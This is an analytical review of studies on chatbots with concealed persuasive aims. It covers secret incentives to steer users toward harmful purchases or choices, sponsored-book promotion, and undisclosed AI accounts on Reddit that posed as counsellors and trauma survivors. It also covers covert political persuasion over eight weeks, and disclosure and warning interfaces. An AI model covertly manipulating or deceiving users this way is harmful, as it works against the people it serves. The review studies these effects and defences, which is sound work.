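The harmful versions shifted beliefs by 8 to 9 points more than the neutral ones, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Only the harmful versions hid an aim, argued for one option and could choose from a list of manipulative tactics, so this difference is the combined effect of all three.

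The prosocial versions show that secrecy and tactics are not enough to change people's views. They were told, like the harmful versions, to hide the incentive, make the favoured option seem best and consider the same tactics, yet they had little effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants already agreed with the prosocial position, which left little room for change. That seems plausible, since most people believe that rest is good for them. If so, the experiment can't show whether a harmful aim is inherently more persuasive than a prosocial one.

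Shen and colleagues also report that the four versions with an incentive shifted beliefs by 5.8 points on average. This figure is hard to reconcile with the results for the separate groups, which would average about 4.2 if the groups were about equal in size, as the published tests imply. The difference between harmful and prosocial incentives is much larger and doesn't depend on this figure.

Personalisation added less than a point to the effect of the harmful versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants found almost the same average change, 15.8 points compared with 15.7. But these averages measure the size of the change, not its direction, so they include people who moved away from the incentive or just gave a slightly different rating the second time. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that another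 model's hidden aim would have the same effect.

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the shifts. Four models read each conversation, the statement and the participant's initial rating, then estimated the final rating. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the shifts, and its predictions were off by 14 points on average. Some of the correlation may come from the initial rating, since a person who starts at 95 can hardly go up. The models' predictions would need to be more accurate than one based on that rating alone to show that reading the conversation helped.

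GPT-4o predicted best when the chatbot was personalised and had a harmful incentive (0.54). When the chatbot was personalised and prosocial, the four models scored only 0.18 to 0.34. Information about the participant's personality and background made little difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that models underestimate belief shifts, but this was true mainly of GPT-4o, while Gemini and Llama overestimated them.

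### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Banning sophisticated psychological tactics might be enough to protect users if a hidden aim is effective only when combined with them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that were given a list of such tactics with chatbots that were not. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a probable scam, a product over the budget and a cheap product with a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with a version of GPT-4o.

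A neutral chatbot tried to help the user. A manipulative chatbot had a secret scoring system that awarded it 100 points if the user preferred one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same scoring system and a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Change in the preferred option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
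|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful changes in purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent with the chatbot that had a hidden aim. The gap is large in both sets of figures. But the neutral chatbot was actively looking for the best option, so the gap measures the difference between good advice and manipulative advice. The study had no group that decided alone, so one can't tell how many people the manipulative chatbots left worse off than if they had received no advice.

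The list of tactics made no difference to how often people changed to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This is true in practice, since an operator doesn't need to know any psychology, but the result doesn't show that tactics are useless. The version without the list also had instructions to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o had presumably learned plenty of strategies from its training text.

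The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9 percent of participants who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent for the version without it and none for the neutral one. The groups were small, so these percentages are imprecise. Most participants still called the manipulative chatbots helpful.

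In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the same question with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. A comparison group read a set of information cards that also favoured one side.

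On public policy, both chatbots changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two chatbots. On investments, the explicitly manipulative chatbot was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more views than the chatbot without manipulative instructions, which strengthened existing views less often than the cards did. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for only some subjects.

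The cards were also one-sided, so one-sidedness alone can't explain the chatbots' advantage over them. That advantage may come from the conversation, from the larger number of arguments or from adapting to each person's objections. Secrecy is a less likely explanation, because the cards, which simulated ordinary sources such as search results and product reviews, didn't announce their slant either.

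Beliefs also changed more readily than behaviour. Compared with the cards, both chatbots made people more willing to sign a petition on the policy, but not more willing to donate part of their bonus. On supplements, neither chatbot clearly affected whether people gave up money for a trial or asked to consult an adviser. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so these patterns may not hold everywhere.

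### Steering shoppers

Commercial aims are easier to study because a purchase is a definite choice. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant subtly steered people towards one of two products. The assistant had instructions not to lie, and the purchases were hypothetical. About 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39 percent did not notice the steering.

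The 36 percent is the gap between two assistants that steered users in opposite directions. If both were equally effective, each changed about 18 percent of choices compared with an assistant that had no preference. The steering also worked on people who noticed it, though less strongly. This suggests that awareness offers limited protection, but the researchers did not assign awareness at random, so the people who noticed may have been more suspicious by nature, or the assistant may have pushed them harder.

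In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic experiment in which 2,012 American readers chose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and the others talked to one of five recent models.

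| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

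If participants had chosen at random, 20 percent of their choices would have been sponsored books. Putting sponsored books first in a chat therefore had a small effect, while telling the chatbot to promote them shifted about a third of all choices to them. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias score zero. Only 22.3 percent of participants who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, compared with 14.6 percent of those whose chatbot hid its intent.

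Much of the effect probably came from how the chatbots described books without a sponsor: they added caveats or used only a few flat phrases. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more, whereas extravagant praise did not predict their choice. The researchers did not control which techniques the models used, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that people pay too little attention to what a selective source leaves out.

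Concealment can mean that nobody tells the user about an aim, or that the chatbot tries to make the aim hard to notice. Salvi and colleagues' results show that these can have opposite effects. Instructing the chatbots to hide the aim made them much less persuasive, because it changed what they wrote. On average, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books without the instruction, but only 29 words longer with it. An operator who wants to escape detection must therefore give up some influence, although the 40.7 percent reached with the instruction is still well above what placement alone achieved.

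The labelled version comes closer to testing the effect of not telling users that books are sponsored. The chatbots promoted the books in almost the same way as in the unlabelled version, although they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, which is about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's advantage over neutral descriptions. This difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points, so the labels may have a moderate benefit.

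Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third in every group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they offered the exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along. Most people who had chosen to keep their book did so again, which could mean that they had come to like it or that one dollar was too little to make them reconsider.

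*Ads that Talk Back (2024)* reports an experiment with 179 people on advertisements inside a chatbot's ordinary answers. When the advertising was not disclosed, participants found the answers containing it more credible and helpful than answers without it. When it was disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although 49 percent still did not notice any advertisements. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure changes how people see a chatbot, but it does not show whether disclosure would lead them to buy fewer of the advertised products.

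### How chatbots label advertising

As of May 2026, the makers of the main commercial chatbots said that their chatbots did not put paid recommendations into answers. Qiu and Mei (2026) compiled the companies' official descriptions in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

| Service | Advertising according to the company |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for some users of the Free and Go plans |
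| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Shopping help, but no disclosed paid placement; Meta may use conversations to target ads elsewhere |
| Perplexity | Product listings in which advertisers cannot buy a place |
| Claude | No ads or unrequested product placements |

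These statements come from the companies themselves, not from an audit. If they are accurate, the ads resemble the placement conditions in Salvi and colleagues' experiment more than the persuasive conditions. Qiu and Mei point out that a label works only when there is a separate advertisement to attach it to. If a sponsor paid for a chatbot to mention competing products' drawbacks more often, there would be no particular sentence to label as the advertisement.

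### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

In laboratory experiments, people agree to take part and learn about the hidden aim afterwards. Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask users for consent when they tested AI persuasion on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

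According to Jaidka and Ahmed, language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, an LLM judge picked the best one in a tournament, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics as inferred from earlier posts, and some came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. The models also had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations.

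The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers withdrew their paper, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to analyse 1,532 of them. The accounts claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity in 43 percent of these comments and appealed to their own experience in 65 percent. One account wrote that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than political analysts. Such claims are false when a machine makes them, so the accounts made false statements as well as concealing information. Three-quarters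 of the comments also cited outside sources, and 93 percent disagreed with or corrected the other person.

Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority. That contrast suggests the AI comments were unusual in style, but the human comments came from other threads and may have covered other subjects. The AI comments had also won a tournament against fifteen alternatives, so they don't represent what the models would normally write.

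The data provide little evidence about persuasion. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and according to public reports, the accounts received between 6 and 12 deltas each. One can't judge whether this is high without the rate for comparable human comments in the same threads. A delta is also a public concession by someone who asked for opposing arguments, and it doesn't measure how much their belief changed. The released comments don't show which model or strategy produced each one, so they can't be used to test whether personalisation helped. Every account posed as human, so the experiment could not measure how the pretence affected persuasion.

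Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment or to the profiling, and that the forum prohibits undisclosed bots. They particularly objected to accounts that posed as trauma survivors or counsellors. Some also doubted the experiment's validity, because the researchers could not be sure that the users replying to them were human. In a message that the moderators published, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking it. They also said that they had checked every comment by hand before it appeared. This might have caught dangerous advice, but it does not resolve the objections about consent and impersonation. The subject's importance is also a weaker justification when researchers can study the same questions with volunteers.

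### The same chatbot with its aim disclosed

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a comparison that isolates the effect of concealing a chatbot's aim. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

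One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The server that ran the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adjust its behaviour to the notice.

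Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. This suggests that about half of the persuasive effect depended on users not knowing the aim. The AI label probably made no difference because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, but this knowledge alone would not have protected these participants.

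People who knew the instructions argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, so they had not lost interest. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, so a few unusual topics are unlikely to have produced it.

It is less certain that secrecy about the aim, by itself, doubles a chatbot's influence. Participants who saw the notice also learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which would make many people distrust it even if they had no objection to the policy. A notice with only the words "this chatbot will argue for the policy" might have reduced persuasion less. However, the researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants who saw no notice may already have suspected an aim. The difference could be larger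 when users expect impartial help. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because the notice made them reluctant to admit that the chatbot had influenced them.

The notice worked much better than the labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which most likely removed about a sixth of the effect, perhaps partly because the notice explained what the chatbot was trying to do and how. A "Sponsored" label describes only the book, so readers must work out for themselves that the surrounding advice is biased too. The stakes also differed, since a reader who wants a good thriller loses little by accepting a sponsored one, while someone who learns that a campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions has good reason to discount its arguments.

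None of the experiments on personal, financial or health advice included a group that knew the chatbot's aim. Shen and colleagues could add one by telling some participants, before the conversation, that the chatbot aims to get them to spend more or rely on it for company. Such a warning might well have a larger effect than in politics, because people expect a campaign to take sides but usually assume that an adviser is acting in their interest.

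## Covert persuasion in everyday use

In most experiments on concealed aims, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. Ordinary users choose their own topics, so an operator who wants to change their minds about a policy has to either wait until it comes up or find an excuse to mention it. In *covert persuasion*, a chatbot tries to change a user's view without saying so, by working the attempt into a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment that followed people's use of a chatbot over several weeks rather than in a single survey session.

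### The eight-week experiment

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot platform they had built. The platform could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data. Their average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

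On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 most active participants into three groups. One group of 1,106 kept the unchanged chatbot. Another 1,422 got a chatbot that quietly argued against their own view of universal basic income. The remaining 632 used the unchanged chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone received four dollars for each week they had at least ten conversations.

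Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. An AI company might also plausibly want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. They told the covert chatbot to watch for chances to bring up basic income, explain what it is, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject out if no natural opening arose. A second model looked for forced mentions and removed any in a reply's final paragraph.

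In the final survey, the chatbot openly argued a case. The other groups chatted about autumn instead. Arguing openly is different from showing people the chatbot's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

### How few people received the message

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had encountered the topic. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

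Even with these additions, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, or roughly two of the average participant's 65 or so. These mentions were concentrated among people who talked about suitable subjects. If they had been spread evenly, about nine in ten people would have seen at least one.

Arguments for a basic income were easier to slip into conversations than arguments against it. Participants whose chatbot favoured the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it. The favourable chatbot often mentioned no drawbacks, while the unfavourable one often conceded the policy's supposed benefits before expressing doubt. The favourable chatbot moved opponents of the policy by 0.057 standard deviations, and the unfavourable one moved supporters by 0.022. The open conversation moved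 opponents less than supporters, so this difference didn't arise simply because opponents were easier to persuade. One-sidedness and more frequent mentions may both have helped the favourable chatbot, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views of basic income (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
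| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the chatbot's sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Users' rating: "trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Users' rating: "felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

Velez and colleagues call the covert effect on the three-question index statistically significant, using the one-sided test they had registered in advance, but the 95 percent interval starts just below zero. For the hypothetical vote, they counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes and everything else as a no. The covert effect on this measure is not distinguishable from zero. Seven surveys during the eight weeks also showed no detectable effect and no clear growth over time.

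In a separate test before the launch, single conversations about basic income with the same two models shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations (DeepSeek) and 0.82 (Claude), so an unpersuasive chatbot doesn't explain the result.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step, so they measure only the second. Across a whole group:

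average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

The formula makes it possible to estimate how much the covert chatbot moved the people it reached. Velez and colleagues counted someone as reached if the chatbot had actually argued its assigned side, which is stricter than mentioning the subject. Among people who took the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share reached by 51 percentage points:

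effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 SD

This assumes that the instruction influenced nobody else. If covert arguments had been rarer than the open conversation but just as effective, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The tenfold gap between the two methods therefore has two causes. Many people never received the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two, and those who did were less persuaded, which accounts for a factor of about five.

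The shorter length of the covert arguments seems to explain only part of their weaker effect. Each covert passage had about a quarter as many words on basic income as the open conversation, but people who received covert arguments had an average of 2.7 such conversations, so they read perhaps 150 words in total. If only the number of words mattered, their views should have moved about 70 percent as far as those of people in the open conversation, but they moved only about 20 percent as far. A couple of sentences in a conversation about a household budget probably get less attention than a discussion of the policy itself, in which the chatbot can also answer the user's objections.

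Timing also matters because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas covert arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. Among the quarter of respondents whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after correcting for exposure. These respondents talk about different things from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

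Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. They therefore don't know how long the open conversation's effect lasted. In an experiment on immigration policy by Chen and colleagues, 57 percent of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded at these rates, it would have dropped to between 0.13 and 0.2 standard deviations, four to six times the covert effect. But many of the covert arguments came in the last three weeks, after the changes to the platform, and had less time to fade, so a fair ratio probably lies between this range and the published tenfold difference.

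More covert conversations did not appear to produce a larger effect. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each participant would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message was weak, but it is not strong evidence because the expected difference was tiny. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, a rise of one standard deviation in predicted openings would have increased it by roughly 0.01 to 0.02. The interval for this figure runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows steadily with more conversations or doesn't grow at all.

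### The gap between experiments and campaigns

In experiments, chatbots now persuade people more effectively than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

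Campaigns have had trouble using this ability because voters can ignore their messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose text-message chatbots got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters they contacted. In the immigration experiment, a conversation raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. Even if support had risen that much among the voters who replied, it would have risen by only about 0.2 points among all voters contacted. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to expand.

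Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still underperformed the polls. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since advertisements are a different medium and many other things influence an election. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Users come to a popular chatbot every day, so its operator has an advantage over a campaign and needs only an occasion to raise the subject.

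### How often users raise politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that this is the upper end of Anthropic's estimate.

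The platform built by Velez and colleagues had a similar pattern. During the eight weeks, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3 percent immigration, 0.04 percent abortion and 1.8 percent economic problems. An operator who wanted to argue covertly about abortion would therefore have had far fewer opportunities than the researchers had for basic income.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* classifies conversations from April and May 2026 by their main subject. Politics accounted for about half a percent of conversations, about the same as home furnishing, and only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about a fifth.

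Political use of chatbots rises sharply just before people vote, which averages over ordinary weeks don't show. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections, about ten times the election share in September. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests, so they would have trouble noticing what a slanted answer left out. The field experiment ended on 28 September, before this peak.

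A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of users. If each conversation has a 0.51 percent chance of being about elections, someone who has 80 conversations over eight weeks has about a one-in-three chance of discussing elections at least once. The true share of users is probably lower, because politically interested people account for many of these conversations. Velez and colleagues add that these people tend to have the firmest views.

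### The price of persuading covertly

Although the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income, the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than the unchanged group did (by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on average. Each of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

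Measured in standard deviations, the platform's ratings fell more than three times as much as views of basic income shifted. Covert persuasion therefore seems to do a company more harm than good, but the size of the harm is uncertain because the covert group's trust in the platform did not fall and they sent about as many messages as the others. Participants were paid for their conversations, so their use may not show what dissatisfied customers would do.

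Openly persuasive replies would probably have annoyed users more. The researchers took 437 messages that had led to a covert mention and generated new replies to them with the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict users' preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of the pairs. An operator could gain influence by having the chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to leave and outside auditors more likely to find the pattern.

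### How far the result carries

Some features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. People's views on basic income should be relatively easy to change, and similar ideas have had supporters in both American parties. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments also kept participants talking, and the suggested topics gave the chatbot chances to persuade them.

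Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The instruction allowed only a sentence or two, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade or feed them slanted sources. Participants had known the platform for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. They also answered a survey question about basic income repeatedly, which could have made them stick to their earlier answers. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a real operator would push everyone in the same direction. That operator might find it easier to win over the undecided, who made up only 7 percent of this sample.

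The evidence from Velez and colleagues supports the claim that a chatbot's brief asides have little effect when the user did not raise the subject. They conclude more broadly that a company would have to persuade overtly to have a meaningful effect. But in their social media test, the chatbot also hid its aim, and the effect was much larger (0.168 standard deviations). The researchers group that test with overt persuasion because they required participants to discuss the topic. If an ordinary user asked about social media unprompted, however, the same slant would be hidden, and the chatbot would not need to bring up the subject. The effect may therefore depend more on whether the user asks about the subject than on whether the chatbot announces its aim.

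The researchers acknowledge that small effects could still matter in a close election. Surveys cited by Free Systems suggest that about half of American adults use chatbots. If they all used the same one and it raised their support for a ballot measure by 1 percentage point, overall support would rise by about half a point, assuming that users and non-users vote at the same rate. That could decide a very close vote. But several companies share the market, and the 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or more than 3 points. Steering users towards one party's positions on many subjects would give an operator more chances to influence them, but it would also leave auditors more evidence.

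Requests for personal advice are a greater concern because users are asking the very question whose answer the operator wants to influence. Users sought personal advice in about 6 percent of the one million Claude conversations that Anthropic examined, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Anthropic reports that 27 percent of these conversations were about health and 11 percent about personal finance. Health advice therefore made up about 1.6 percent of all conversations and financial advice about 0.7 percent, both more than elections did in September 2026.

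Advice of this kind can change what people do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and the conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economics hardly changed, so they seem to have followed the advice without learning much about the reasons for it. An adviser with a hidden aim can have a large effect on stated preferences, as in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

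People do not always act on advice they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Some effects may have cancelled out if different conversations pushed people in different directions. This would not happen with a chatbot that was always set up to favour the same sponsor.

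These studies of advice also assigned people a conversation, so the effects they found may be smaller in daily life, where users can compare prices, ask a doctor or forget the answer before acting on it. But the main obstacle in the basic income experiment, the shortage of openings for persuasion in conversation, would largely disappear when users ask for advice. To measure the remaining influence, researchers could repeat the field experiment with a chatbot that favours certain products only when users ask what to buy, and record their purchases.

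## Whether users notice, and what warnings do

A parent who notices that the sponsored answer about school uniforms gives only one side may trust the chatbot less, change their mind less or decide not to buy from the manufacturer, but may also do none of these. People can also resist a chatbot's persuasion without suspecting anything. Most studies measure only some of these four outcomes (noticing, trust, belief and action), and a remedy can improve one while barely affecting another.

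### Noticing a slant

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, ran two early tests of what people notice in chatbot-style answers. In one, 27 crowd workers each rated how diverse and balanced the viewpoints were in ten short answers. The researchers wrote three versions of each answer. One covered several viewpoints equally, another mentioned several but developed only one, and the third gave a single viewpoint. For example, the balanced answer about Watergate's effect on Richard Nixon's legacy described his disgrace and the later recovery of his reputation, while the single-viewpoint answer described only the disgrace. Workers rated the one-sided versions lower, and their familiarity with the subject made no clear difference.

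In the other test, 96 workers rated answers that were either correct or contained errors, with or without a source. One false answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain for its Malbec wine, which growers there do not produce. The errors hardly affected how accurate the workers thought the answers were. This makes sense, because readers can see from the text that an answer develops only one viewpoint but need outside knowledge to recognise a false statement. However, the researchers had made the flaws easy to detect and asked each worker about balance ten times in a row, a prompt that ordinary users do not get.

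Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people, mostly in their twenties, for *The Siren Song of LLMs*. For each of 11 manipulative patterns, participants read a manipulative answer and a neutral answer to the same question, and said whether they saw any manipulation. On average they recognised about 7.5 patterns, with individual totals from 2 to 11. Thirty-one people noticed unrequested product recommendations in an answer about lighting and sleep, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery. People who missed a pattern often took it for ordinary politeness or thoroughness, or trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement.

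In 57 of 310 cases (18.4 percent), participants preferred the manipulative answer even after recognising the pattern. These cases presumably include patterns that the interviewer had to explain first. Only one of 31 people preferred the answer with product recommendations, but 7 of 27 preferred a politically slanted answer and 8 of 25 preferred the flattering one. One participant didn't entirely believe a flattering estimate of their intelligence but still liked getting a definite number.

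People are much less likely to notice bias when nobody asks them to look for it. Fewer than a quarter of the shoppers who used Salvi and colleagues' unlabelled persuasive chatbot said they had noticed a bias. Shoppers expect recommendations, though, which makes a biased one harder to spot. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of the people given a writing assistant that made slanted suggestions called those suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Users in the eight-week field experiment rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as only slightly more biased than the unmodified one.

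People who notice a slant may be no better protected from it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports another result from the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which Democrats and Republicans talked to partisan chatbots. About half of the people with a slanted chatbot identified the slant afterwards, yet it influenced them as much as the others. The researchers could not randomly assign who noticed, and a chatbot that pushed harder may have been both easier to notice and more persuasive, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat awareness of a slant as evidence that somebody resisted it.

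### Marking tactics during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured all of these outcomes except actual behaviour. DISARM is a chat interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they appear. The researchers analysed data from 488 Americans, who rated eight statements from 0 to 100 and gave their confidence in each rating. Participants then chose one of the subjects on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent seven to ten messages about it to a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In every conversation, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer the user towards a harmful aim, such as taking high risks with money.

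After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tagged earlier replies that contained a manipulative tactic. After a short tutorial, participants were free to continue the conversation. A small tag appeared under each further manipulative reply, and clicking on it highlighted the relevant words and showed the tactic's name, how it might work and the incentive behind it. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without these features.

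| Outcome | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
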